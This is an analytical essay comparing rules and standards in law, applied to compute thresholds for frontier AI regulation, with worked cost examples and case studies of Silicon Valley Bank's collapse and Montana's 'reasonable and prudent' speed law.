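Here is an example with invented figures. A government can spend $10 million on research and drafting to produce a precise rule for AI developers, or $1 million on a standard. Each application costs $0.05 million under the rule and $0.5 million under the standard. The rule therefore costs $9 million more to write and saves $0.45 million per application, so n* = 9 / 0.45 = 20.

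| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10.25 million | $3.5 million |
| 20 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 200 | $20 million | $101 million |

The break-even point is sensitive to the figures. If lawyers could apply the standard for $0.1 million instead of $0.5 million, it would rise from 20 applications to 180. The formula also assumes that the two laws sort cases equally well, so it leaves out the cost of errors.

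Counting lawsuits would badly understate n because, as Kaplow points out, a rule may guide many people who never go to court. His example is dry cleaners, which are small, numerous and poorly placed to research the chemicals they use. It makes sense for the government to do that research once and tell them all how to dispose of their waste. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the government may never recover the cost of writing a detailed rule.

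An agency may also choose the wrong form because it doesn't pay all the costs. Kaplow notes that regulators may care more about their own expenses than about private ones, a point he credits to the legal scholar Colin Diver. Suppose the agency in the example pays the whole cost of writing the law but only a fifth of the cost of each application, with companies paying the rest. The rule then saves the agency $0.09 million per application, so the agency breaks even at 100 applications. Between 20 and 100 applications, a standard would save the agency money but cost the country more.

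### Five developers or two hundred

If an AI law covers only five developers and each needs one decision, the standard in the example saves $6.75 million. An official could spend weeks on each company for less than the cost of researching a good rule. This is a serious argument against bright lines at the frontier, where companies are few and differ a good deal.

But a law that covers five developers may leave many more companies unsure whether it covers them. If 200 companies train models and each has to find out, the rule saves $81 million. Most of them would have no duties under the law, but under the standard they would have to pay to learn that.

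That figure is probably too high, because a small startup would not buy a $500,000 assessment. Suppose instead that five companies need the full assessment and, under the standard, the other 195 pay $50,000 each for a lawyer's opinion. Under a compute threshold, those 195 pay nothing because they know they are far below it. The standard then costs $13.25 million and the rule $10.25 million, so the rule is still cheaper, but by $3 million rather than $81 million.

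Companies far below a compute threshold can confirm that they are below it at little expense, because a rough estimate is enough. Only companies near the threshold need a careful count. A laboratory that trains a model with about 10^23 operations is a thousand times below the 10^26 threshold, so its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the answer.

Yo Shavit and Joshua Achiam, who have both worked at OpenAI, disagreed about FLOP limits in June 2026. Shavit defended them as a way to protect smaller models, and Achiam criticised them. Kaplow's model supports Shavit to the extent that this protection consists of sparing small developers a legal inquiry, but it doesn't show that their models should be exempt. If small models are often dangerous, skipping the inquiry will often exempt models that the law should cover.

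Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* observes that developers were rapidly increasing the compute they spent on reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems. If that stage continues to add more capability per operation than the initial training, a model well below an existing threshold could become more capable than the models the threshold was meant to cover. A small developer could still apply the rule cheaply, but knowing whether a model exceeds the threshold would be less useful to the public.

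California's legislature faced this choice over SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. An earlier text covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and models expected to be about as capable as one trained with that many operations in 2024. The developer of a smaller but unusually efficient model would have had to compare it with a hypothetical 2024 model. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reports that legislators deleted the comparison and required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million.

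The change replaced a standard with two numbers, which made the bill easier to apply but narrower. thezvi thought the change severely weakened the bill. The deleted test could have covered some of the smaller models that Newsom later complained the bill would miss. The dollar figure still left some room for judgment, because developers had to "reasonably" assess what the computing power would cost at average market prices.

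A threshold that protects small models does not necessarily protect small companies. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee added a revenue test to SB 53's definition of a large developer "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The bill already had a compute threshold, but a startup with enough investment can train a large model before it has much revenue.

Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper also depends on how often the law requires a fresh decision. By June 2025, twelve developers had disclosed 33 models above 10^25, according to Epoch AI's count. On the invented figures, if the law needs one decision per developer, the rule costs $10.6 million in total and the standard $7 million. If it needs one per model, the rule costs $11.65 million and the standard $17.5 million.

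The number of models is likely to grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. A law that needs a decision for each model would then be far past the break-even point in the example, though they did not forecast how many companies would develop the models.

A statute can use rules for some questions and standards for others. Hundreds of companies may need to know whether they are covered, but only the few that are covered need to know what precautions to take. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports a rule for coverage and may support a standard for precautions. California's SB 53 is close to this pattern. It uses numerical thresholds to determine which developers must publish a safety framework and leaves much of the framework's content to them.

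### Rules that go out of date

The government saves money with a rule only if the rule lasts long enough. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a manufacturer that omits a safety device from a product. The device may be too expensive to be justified one year but cheap enough the next. A rule that lets manufacturers omit it soon becomes wrong, whereas a standard that requires any device worth its cost will require this one as soon as its price falls enough.

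AI changes quickly, which is a strong objection to a fixed compute threshold. Suppose a government has to rewrite its rule from scratch for another $10 million, while the standard needs no rewriting. At a saving of $0.45 million per application, each new version would recover its cost after about 22 applications. That would take about four and a half years at five applications a year, but about six weeks at 200 a year.

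A revision should also cost less than the original research if someone has recorded what the number was for. In comments on a draft report for California, LawAI, a research institute that works on AI law, recommended that laws state their purpose, provide for periodic reviews and name a capable body to update them. That body would also need information and expertise. A drafter should count the cost of these arrangements as part of the cost of a rule.

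Kaplow adds that rules can change faster than people assume. Legislatures amend tax codes often, and agencies revise detailed environmental regulations. The prospect of change makes a rule less valuable, but people still benefit from its clear guidance until it changes. When a standard changes without announcement, companies have to spend more to predict it.

The FRONTIER Act would make the compute threshold easy to raise but not to lower. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, lowering the threshold would take most of the work of writing a new rule, including months or years of negotiation in Congress.

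Courts can also turn a standard into a rule over time. Korobkin imagines a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. A court decides that an apartment without heat is uninhabitable, and later courts treat that decision as binding. Landlords now have a rule about heat, although they may still have to guess whether insects or a leaking roof would make an apartment uninhabitable.

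Kaplow asks why a legal system should wait for a court case to settle a law's content, since it eventually writes the rule anyway and nobody benefits from it until then. The best reason to wait is that officials may learn something, but they could often learn more by commissioning a study than from whichever case happens to reach a court. With five frontier developers, useful cases might be years apart. A regulator that wanted to learn from experience would do better to collect incident reports from all five than to wait for one of them to end up in court.

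### Detail is a separate choice

A speed limit is overinclusive when it forbids the rested driver from doing 70 on an empty road. Kaplow attributes this kind of problem to simplicity, which lawmakers can avoid without giving up rules. He also warns against comparing a simple rule with a standard that a court applies with unlimited time and money.

| | Content fixed in advance | Content decided afterwards |
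|---|---|---|
| Simple | 65 miles per hour everywhere | "Reasonable speed", judged only by speed and type of road |
| Detailed | 65 in dry weather, 55 in rain and 40 in fog, with lower limits for lorries | "Reasonable speed", judged by weather, traffic, tyres and the driver's tiredness |

A detailed speed rule would prohibit the driver from going 60 in fog without adding any discretion. A court that applied the simple version of the standard would still overlook the worn tyres. Kaplow observes that tax codes and safety regulations are often much more detailed than what a jury would produce if a lawyer simply asked it for the right tax or precautions.

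Executive Order 14110 provided a little of this detail by setting a separate threshold for biological models, and lawmakers could set more thresholds for other kinds of training or use.

Each distinction in a law costs money, because the government has to research it, companies have to understand it and officials have to check it. Kaplow argues that the burden on companies may be smaller than it looks, because people learn the details only when they expect to benefit from knowing them. He imagines complicated rules about which roads lorries may use to carry hazardous materials. Most drivers never carry such materials and can ignore the rules, while the few who carry them regularly have good reason to learn the rules. High spending on compliance can therefore mean that a law's details are guiding the people they were written for.

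The same could hold for a detailed AI rule if it began with a quick test that let most companies stop reading. But detail improves a rule only if lawmakers know which details matter. They know that fog makes driving more dangerous, though they may not know which features of an AI model predict danger. If they don't, a longer definition may be no more accurate than the original compute threshold.

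Before Kaplow, Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner treated precision as a matter of degree in "An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking" (1974). They argued that lawmakers should make a law more precise until further precision would cost more than it saved. Precise laws give people better guidance and make lawsuits cheaper to resolve. But they take more effort to produce, partly because legislators have to agree on each detail, and they go out of date sooner. Kaplow separated the question of how much detail a law has from the question of when someone supplies it.

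Colin Diver offered a more practical checklist in "The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules" (1983). He wanted a rule to be transparent, meaning that its words have a clear and accepted meaning for its users; accessible, meaning that they can apply it without excessive effort; and congruent, meaning that it produces the behaviour its authors intended.

Diver applied these tests to rules for when airline pilots should stop flying. A ban on flying after age 60 is transparent and accessible, but it grounds some healthy pilots and lets some unfit ones fly. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" matches the purpose better, but pilots and officials can't be sure what it means. A long set of tables combining experience, blood pressure and other measurements could be clear and closer to the purpose, but it would take a lot of work to apply.

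A threshold of 10^26 operations does well on accessibility, because developers usually know roughly how much computing power they have used. It is also fairly transparent if the law defines which operations count. Sacks and Newsom doubt the congruence of compute thresholds, for opposite reasons. Replacing the number with "unreasonable risk" would address their objections in theory but make the law less transparent. A long series of capability tests might address them in practice, if such tests exist, but smaller developers would have to pay for the tests just to learn whether they were exempt.

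### When only the companies know the cost

Kaplow's comparison assumes that a regulator can find out what it needs to know if it spends enough. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator who knows a precaution's benefits but not its cost to each company. Their main example is bank capital requirements, but the model applies to precautions in general.

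Each company either takes the precaution or doesn't. The precaution gives the public a benefit of σ. It costs c_L at a low-cost company and c_H at a high-cost one, with c_L < σ < c_H, so only low-cost companies should take it. The regulator has to set one requirement for everybody and can't tell the companies apart.

If the regulator uses a rule, it must rely on an estimate of p, the share of companies with low costs. The average gain from requiring the precaution is σ − [p × c_L + (1 − p) × c_H], which is positive when p exceeds (c_H − σ) / (c_H − c_L). Suppose, again with invented figures, that better security for a model's weights is worth $6 million to the public and costs some developers $2 million and others $12 million. The regulator should require it if more than 60 per cent of developers have low costs. At 70 per cent the average gain is $1 million per developer, and at 50 per cent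 the average loss is $1 million.

With a standard, the regulator first announces a general duty of care and watches what companies do. If many of them improve their security early, it can infer that the work is cheap for most companies and require it of the rest. A regulator that wrote a rule at the start could not have known this. But under a standard some companies guess wrong, and either spend too much at first or pay more to make the change later.

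Standards have the advantage when regulators are very unsure about costs and companies can adjust cheaply. The advantage is greatest with many small companies, because none of them can affect the regulator's conclusion by its own behaviour as much as a single large company can. Suppose that security work costs a low-cost developer $2 million before it builds its systems and $10 million afterwards. If the developer does nothing at first, the regulator finds that the work now costs more than its $6 million benefit and lets the matter drop. The developer can foresee this, so it has a reason to do nothing. A rule announced in advance would have led it to do the work early, for a net gain of $4 million.

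Kotowski and colleagues say that most real markets lie somewhere between these cases. Frontier AI is probably nearer to the single large company, which complicates the advice to use a standard for five developers. A regulator can easily make five decisions one at a time, but each company may be large enough to influence what the regulator comes to regard as reasonable. The regulator may still learn enough to make the standard worthwhile, as the paper acknowledges.

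Two of the paper's assumptions fit AI less well. It assumes the benefit of the precaution is known, but people disagree widely about how much harm an AI safety measure prevents. It also assumes that strategic behaviour cannot affect rules, because the regulator writes them before companies act. But companies lobby over the text of a rule, as the dispute about Anthropic's draft bill shows. A large company can try to influence either a rule or a standard, though at different times.

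### Advice, hindsight and fairness

Korobkin accepts much of the economic case for rules in frequent disputes, with some qualifications. One is that standards aren't always expensive to follow. A manufacturer that may dump waste only where this is "reasonable" might have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. But if the law requires only what is commercially reasonable, the company can look at what similar manufacturers do, which may be easier than learning a complicated rule.

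AI developers could likewise save on advice if the law required them to follow accepted industry practice. A small company could copy a published safety framework instead of commissioning its own study. But if five companies set the practice, the law would require roughly what those five had already chosen to do.

Korobkin's larger objection is that economic models assume people respond rationally to the law. Among other biases, he considers self-serving bias, the tendency to read uncertain facts in one's own favour. A developer and a regulator who disagree about "reasonable care" may each expect to win, and so go to court instead of settling. It is harder for both to expect to win when the question is whether 1.2 × 10^26 operations exceeds a threshold of 10^26. Self-serving bias could therefore make standards even more expensive to apply than a rational model predicts.

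Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened. After an AI system has caused serious damage, a jury may find it hard to believe that the developer's precautions looked sensible a year earlier. A numerical rule gives the jury less room for this mistake, because the number was set before the accident. Legislators can make a similar mistake, though, if they choose the number just after a disaster.

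Korobkin also argues that the form of a law can affect what people think they are entitled to and what behaviour they consider acceptable. A driver doing 64 in a 65 zone may feel entitled to that speed, even in rain. A developer just below a compute threshold could likewise come to feel entitled to release a model without outside evaluation, and could resist a lower threshold as the loss of a right. The developer would have no such number to cite under a standard like "reasonable care".

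## Weighing misclassified cases against cheap administration

Legislators who set the minimum driving age at 16 know that some 15-year-olds would drive responsibly and some 17-year-olds won't. Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, built a theory of rules around such cases in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and summarized it the same year in an article, "Rules and the Rule of Law."

On Schauer's account, every rule begins as a generalization, such as that people under 16 don't drive responsibly. Officials can treat the generalization as a rule of thumb and set it aside whenever it fails, so a mature 15-year-old gets a licence. Or they can "entrench" it, in his term, by treating the age limit as a reason in its own right, even when applying it works against its purpose. Schauer counts only entrenched generalizations as rules. An official who corrected every wrong result would be applying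 the standard "responsible drivers only" and using age as evidence of responsibility.

Schauer's most extreme example is *United States v. Locke* (1985). A federal statute required people with mining claims on public land to file a notice each year before 31 December. The Locke family filed on 31 December. The drafters almost certainly meant by the end of the year, but the Supreme Court held the family to the literal deadline. Judges do sometimes override a rule, but Schauer thinks American courts usually do so only when the result is very bad, and let slightly wrong results stand.

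Moore (1991) points out in *Three Concepts of Rules* that Schauer calls a rule's result "wrong" when it conflicts with the goal of the people who made the rule, not when it conflicts with morality. Whether a compute threshold misclassifies a middling model therefore depends on what lawmakers wanted the threshold to do, as in the dispute over Sacks's factor of a hundred.

### Why accept a wrong result

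The usual defence of rules is that people can predict them and rely on them. A developer planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows months ahead that the run will stay below California's threshold of 10^26. Schauer accepts this defence in some settings but thinks people often overstate it. He puts more weight on limiting what officials can do.

Officials also make mistakes when they depart from rules. American police need a court order for electronic surveillance, except in a short list of emergencies. An officer may be convinced, correctly, that tapping one suspect's phone without an order would stop a dangerous criminal and harm nobody else. But a law that let officers act whenever they were convinced of this would also let them act when they were wrong. Schauer asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand cases to one that makes ten.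 He says that someone who rejects the better procedure because of one visible mistake reasons like a gambler who throws a double six and concludes that 12 comes up more often than 7.

Rules also settle who has the authority to decide. The Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. Even if Congress correctly concluded that 35 is now a better sign of maturity, it couldn't change the number by itself. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce official raise its threshold but not lower it, even with good evidence for a lower one.

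Correcting the two kinds of error may require different amounts of authority. Schauer imagines a restaurant that bans dogs. A waiter who admits a guide dog makes an exception to the rule, while a waiter who cites the rule to turn away a bear extends it to an animal it doesn't mention, which seems a bolder use of power. Similarly, a regulator seems to claim less power by exempting a harmless model above a threshold than by imposing duties on a dangerous model below it. Schauer warns that this impression depends on a prior view about whether officials do more damage by acting wrongly or by failing to act.

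Critics reply that following a rule is irrational when it defeats the rule's purpose. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this "rule worship" in 1956. If a threshold exists to find dangerous models and an official knows that a model above it is harmless, the paperwork protects nobody. The official can fully weigh the general benefits of having a rule and still conclude that it is right to make an exception in this case.

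Schauer grants, for the sake of argument, that it would be irrational for the official to follow the rule. He replies that it can still be rational for the legislator to require it, a conflict he calls the asymmetry of authority. The legislator had to write the rule in advance, without knowing which officials would judge their cases well. If she expects officials to make more mistakes when they are free to judge than when they follow the rule, it is rational for her to forbid exceptions and to back the ban with penalties.

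The penalties are a problem in practice, because few societies would punish an official whose disobedience turned out well. Schauer suggests punishing officials only when breaking the rule turns out badly, but then punishing them severely, so that they break it only when they are very sure it will turn out well.

This defence depends on the factual claim that officials with discretion would do more damage than the rule does. Schauer doesn't think this is always true, and he wants lawmakers to judge it separately for each kind of official, country and period. He also suspects that people may exaggerate the errors of active governments compared with those of governments that do too little.

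### One threshold, one panel of reviewers and 200 models

Lawmakers can test that claim by counting the errors on each side and putting a price on them, which Kaplow's break-even formula leaves out. In an example with invented figures, developers train 200 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Covering a harmless model wastes $2 million, and missing a dangerous one costs the public L.

The government can apply the law's duties to every model above a compute threshold. This rule costs $1 million to run and covers 15 dangerous models and 15 harmless ones. Alternatively, the government can pay experts to review every model, at $1 million per model. The experts misjudge 10 per cent of both the dangerous and the harmless models.

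| | Compute threshold | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless models covered | 15 | 18 |
| Cost of running the system | $1 million | $200 million |
| Cost of covering harmless models | $30 million | $36 million |
| Cost of missing dangerous models | 5L | 2L |
| Total | $31 million + 5L | $236 million + 2L |

If L is $50 million, the threshold costs $281 million in total and review costs $336 million. The threshold is cheaper even though it misses more than twice as many dangerous models. The totals are equal when 3L is $205 million, so review becomes cheaper once L exceeds about $68 million.

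Both systems misclassify 20 models, but review misses three fewer dangerous models and covers three more harmless ones. In the example, a missed danger costs $50 million and a needless report costs $2 million, so review's errors do $144 million less harm. Lawmakers who only counted errors, as in Schauer's comparison of six with ten, would overlook this difference and choose the threshold because it costs less to run. Schauer corrects for this in a footnote by multiplying the frequency of errors by the harm they do. However, the government has to spend an extra $199 million on reviewers to get the $144 million reduction in harm.

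Half the models that either system covers are harmless. This happens even with reviewers who are right nine times out of ten, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one. The reviewers wrongly cover ten per cent of the 180 harmless models, which is 18, and correctly identify 18 dangerous ones.

L is an average, because most dangerous models will never cause a disaster. If missing a dangerous model adds a 5 per cent chance of a $1 billion incident, L is $50 million and the threshold is cheaper. At 10 per cent, L is $100 million and review is cheaper, costing $436 million against $531 million for the threshold. Two experts who disagree only about that probability could therefore recommend different forms of law.

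L is also limited to harm that the duty would have prevented. If the duty is to file a report that nobody reads, failing to cover a dangerous model causes the public no extra harm, however much damage the model later does.

### How good the reviewers have to be

The comparison depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. The next table changes their error rate and leaves everything else as it was.

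| Reviewers' error rate, each way | Total cost of review if L is $50 million | Review is cheaper than the threshold if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $268 million | $47 million |
| 10% | $336 million | $68 million |
| 20% | $472 million | $241 million |
| 25% | $540 million | No value of L |

With an error rate of 25 per cent, the reviewers would miss five dangerous models, as many as the threshold does, and wrongly cover 45 harmless ones. The government would pay $200 million for worse results. So although compute is a crude measure, critics who want regulators to judge each model's actual danger still need to show that someone can do this accurately.

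If reviewers err 10 per cent of the time and L is $50 million, review would cost less overall than the threshold as long as each model's review cost less than about $725,000.

The number of models also affects the comparison. Suppose developers also train 1,000 small, harmless models, all far below the threshold. The cost of the threshold doesn't change, but the cost of review rises by $1.2 billion, of which $1 billion pays for the extra reviews and $200 million is wasted on 100 models that the reviewers wrongly cover. L would now have to exceed about $468 million for review to be worthwhile.

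Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay that answers Newsom's criticism of compute thresholds, argues that without a threshold, companies would have to run thousands of expensive evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk, and many startups couldn't afford them. It concedes that testing every model directly might find some dangerous ones that a threshold would miss.

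The argument is strongest against a law that requires a full evaluation of every model. Sensible reviewers would skip a tiny model because of its size rather than spend $1 million evaluating it, which would save most of the $1.2 billion. But they would then be using a compute threshold of their own, and developers wouldn't know where it was.

### Light duties and heavy duties

Lawmakers can also lower the threshold. Suppose it then covers 18 of the 20 dangerous models, as many as the reviewers find, along with 60 harmless ones. The total cost is $121 million + 2L, which is $115 million less than the cost of review, whatever L is. More than three-quarters of the models the lower threshold covers are harmless, but covering each harmless one wastes only $2 million.

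A heavier duty changes this. Suppose a developer must complete a long approval process before releasing a covered model, so that covering a harmless model wastes $20 million. The stricter duty presumably also prevents more harm, so let L rise to $100 million.

| Duty | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (harmless model covered: $2 million; L: $50 million) | $281 million | $221 million | $336 million |
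| Heavy (harmless model covered: $20 million; L: $100 million) | $801 million | $1,401 million | $760 million |

The lower threshold is the cheapest choice for the light duty but by far the most expensive for the heavy one, because delaying 60 harmless products costs much more than asking their developers for reports. Under the heavy duty, the higher threshold costs only slightly more than case-by-case review, and it would have cost less if L had stayed at $50 million ($551 million against $660 million). A heavy duty therefore doesn't always call for case-by-case review. It does make a broad, inaccurate threshold very expensive. Inaccurate reviewers are expensive too, because $360 million of the $760 million cost of review comes from delaying harmless models.

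Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend a similar principle for AI law. They argue that the more crudely a measure tracks risk, the less burdensome and less final the duties attached to it should be, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. They consider compute a very crude measure because it is linked to risk only through several imperfect relationships. More compute tends to reduce a model's training error, lower error tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk.

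Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which developers must notify the government, test their models and assess the risks. The test results would then determine which safety measures each developer must keep in place. They would let a compute threshold trigger a few precautions straight away, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, but a developer could drop these if tests showed they were unnecessary. A mistake that the developer can undo after three months does less harm than a permanent one, so a government can tolerate more such mistakes.

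*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also concludes that compute shouldn't feed directly into high-stakes decisions. Transformer, which strongly defends compute thresholds, calls it "foolish" to use them as the only test of whether a company may deploy a model. Heim and Koessler allow one exception to their general caution. A threshold could determine the required precautions if it were so high that only a handful of well-resourced companies crossed it. The higher threshold in the example fits this exception, and it stays competitive under the heavy duty because it covers so few harmless models.

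Current AI laws mostly stay within this limit. California's law doesn't stop a developer from releasing anything, and under the FRONTIER Act, a model that crossed the threshold could be suspended only after an official made a finding about its risk. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler think the EU's codes of practice should vary the required measures with each model's evaluation results.

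A reporting duty costs a company little if it is covered by mistake, but the duty protects the public only if an official acts on the reports. American bank supervisors had plenty of information about Silicon Valley Bank but did not act on it in time to prevent the bank's collapse.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests and tougher rules on capital and liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly). The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 raised the main threshold to $250 billion, but the Federal Reserve kept the power to apply such standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 it gave most of those banks lighter requirements, an approach known as tailoring.

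Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as the law firm Shearman notes in *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*. When it failed in a bank run in March 2023, it had about $210 billion in assets, which was below the new threshold but far above the old one.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure that was published seven weeks later (Federal Reserve, 2023). The review blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to control its risks. It also blamed the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses as it grew and doing too little about the ones they found. Finally, it concluded that tailoring had lowered the standards for the bank and made supervision less effective.

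According to the review, stricter standards might not have prevented SVB's failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). ABA Banking Journal, a trade publication for bankers, highlighted that concession. Barr nonetheless promised to revisit the requirements for all banks above $100 billion, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023).

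Critics thought the review gave the 2018 law too much of the blame. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argued that the review should instead have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening of financial conditions. The law firm Davis Polk pointed to a separate report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, which was more critical of the supervisors. As Davis Polk reads it, the inspector general blames tailoring for weaker supervision only during the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, which put it above the old threshold and below the new one.

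Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr, arranged another review by an outside firm, Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now describes Barr's report as hurried and limited in scope. Hill (2026) reports in *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* that Starling, in its initial findings published in September 2026, blamed risk aversion and scattered decision-making among supervisory staff rather than deregulation. Supervisors knew by March 2022 that the bank had large unrealized losses and that 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. Yeni Safak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse* reports that examiners thought doing nothing was safer than making a wrong decision.

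Between 2019 and Silicon Valley Bank's failure, supervisors issued 54 formal findings that the bank had to address, but none dealt with its main interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to a speech by Bowman in The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*.

Starling's review hasn't settled the argument. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the review's initial findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they add little new evidence. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* notes that Bowman had long objected to Barr's account and that Randal Quarles has done work for Starling. Quarles was the vice chair for supervision when the Federal Reserve adopted tailoring. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally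 admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, still argues that decisions by the Federal Reserve Board made SVB's failure possible.

Silicon Valley Bank is a clear example of underinclusion. The $250 billion threshold measured assets, while the danger came largely from uninsured depositors and losses on bonds. But one missed bank doesn't show that $250 billion was the wrong number. The threshold also spared other banks the cost of the stricter standards, and those savings count in its favour.

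The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation first estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the stricter standards would have reduced the chance of this failure by 10 percentage points and that the higher threshold exempted 20 banks for five years. The standards would then have saved $2 billion on average, or $20 million per exempt bank per year. If complying would have cost each bank less than that, raising the threshold was a mistake. If the standards would have reduced the chance of failure by only one percentage point, the saving falls to $2 million. Whether the old threshold was better therefore depends partly on how much the standards would have reduced the chance of failure, and the Federal Reserve conceded that the bank might have failed anyway.

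The critics' account of timid supervisors weakens the case against the 2018 law, but it is also evidence against relying on case-by-case judgment. The supervisors had the facts a year in advance and the power to act, but didn't deal with the main risks. A realistic estimate of supervisors' error rate has to count such inaction. A liquidity requirement that applied automatically above $50 billion wouldn't have depended on an examiner's willingness to risk being wrong, so someone could accept all of Starling's findings and still prefer the old threshold. Bowman proposes instead to make clear which official has to decide and to direct supervisors to the most serious risks. If that makes supervisors more reliable, banks below the threshold will need fewer automatic requirements.

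## What happens when the law uses a standard instead

For three years in the 1990s, Montana let motorists drive at any reasonable speed by day, though numerical limits still applied at night. The state had used this law from 1955 until 1974, when a national limit of 55 miles per hour replaced it. Montana returned to the old law in 1995, after Congress dropped the national limit, according to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, from the local radio station KMPT.

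The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1995) prohibited driving faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". Drivers had to consider the traffic, their brakes, their vehicle's weight, the slope, width and surface of the road, and how far ahead they could see. People called it the "reasonable and prudent" law.

### Rudy Stanko's Camaro

In March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's new Camaro for eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour. The road was dry and almost empty, but narrow and hilly, with curves, frost heaves and no shoulders. The patrolman ticketed him, and two juries in turn convicted him. Stanko testified that he drove 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident. He appealed, arguing that the law gave him no way of knowing what speed was illegal.

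The Montana Supreme Court agreed by four votes to three in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). Breidenbach had testified that 85 was too fast but had not said what speed would have been reasonable. The state's attorney general, Joseph Mazurek, couldn't name one either. He told the justices that about 190 officers patrolled the roads and that none had guidelines on the speed at which a violation began. Mazurek answered "It depends" when one justice asked how fast someone could safely assume they were allowed to drive in a sound car on a clear day, with a dry road and light traffic.

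Justice Terry Trieweiler, writing for the majority, objected that drivers had no fair notice of what was a crime, and that the legislature had left police, judges and juries to decide how fast was too fast. The statute's list of conditions didn't help much, because it didn't specify how to weigh them. Suppose one officer in five considered 85 mph unreasonable on a certain road. A driver going that fast would have a 20 per cent chance of a ticket after meeting one patrol, but a 59 per cent chance after meeting four. To be sure of avoiding a ticket, drivers would have had to satisfy the strictest officer in the state.

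Trieweiler added that choosing a safe speed for a hill means calculating how far a driver can see and how far the car takes to stop, which is work for highway engineers. If a driver takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, the car needs about 530 feet to stop from 85 miles per hour and about 345 feet from 65. Breidenbach had kept the Camaro in view while following 249 to 374 feet behind it, which the majority treated as evidence of a clear view. If Stanko could see only 374 feet over the crest of a hill, he could have stopped for a stalled tractor at 65 but not at 85.

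Justice Jim Regnier dissented for roughly this reason. He thought 85 mph was clearly unreasonable on that road, so Stanko had no right to complain that the law might be unclear to someone else. Chief Justice Jean Turnage, also dissenting, wrote that drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years. That overstates the law's record, since the national limit had applied for about half of that time.

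A week later the Montana Supreme Court (1998) relied on the decision to rule that the state could not convict another driver, Leuchtman, for his speed alone. The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year. A later version of the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* sets limits of 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night on ordinary highways, and lets drivers on two-lane roads exceed the limit by 10 to overtake. Even below those limits, it still requires drivers to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed, so a driver doing 60 in fog can break the law.

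The Montana decision is fairly narrow. The court rejected a standard as the only test of speed in a criminal case, but left the laws against careless and reckless driving in place. American courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties, which is the form most AI laws take.

Crash statistics can't show whether the standard worked. Montana had somewhat more than 200 road deaths a year at the time. If the expected number is 220, chance alone can easily move the annual count by 30 in either direction. Even between three-year totals, the difference would have to reach about 70 deaths, or 11 per cent, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Changes in weather, drinking and seat-belt use also affect the number of deaths. And a clear rise after 1995 would still not show that standards are more dangerous than rules, because Montana let people drive faster when it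 replaced the number with a judgment, and a posted limit of 90 might have had the same effect.

### Thirty-one standards and five hundred rules

*Stanko* supports the usual view that rules are more predictable than standards. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) found the opposite when it compared how consistently inspectors applied nursing home law in Australia and the United States. Australia adopted 31 broad standards in 1987 after negotiations with the industry, unions and consumer groups. One called for a "homelike environment", and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. American inspectors had more than 500 federal requirements to check by 1986, and most had over a thousand including state requirements.

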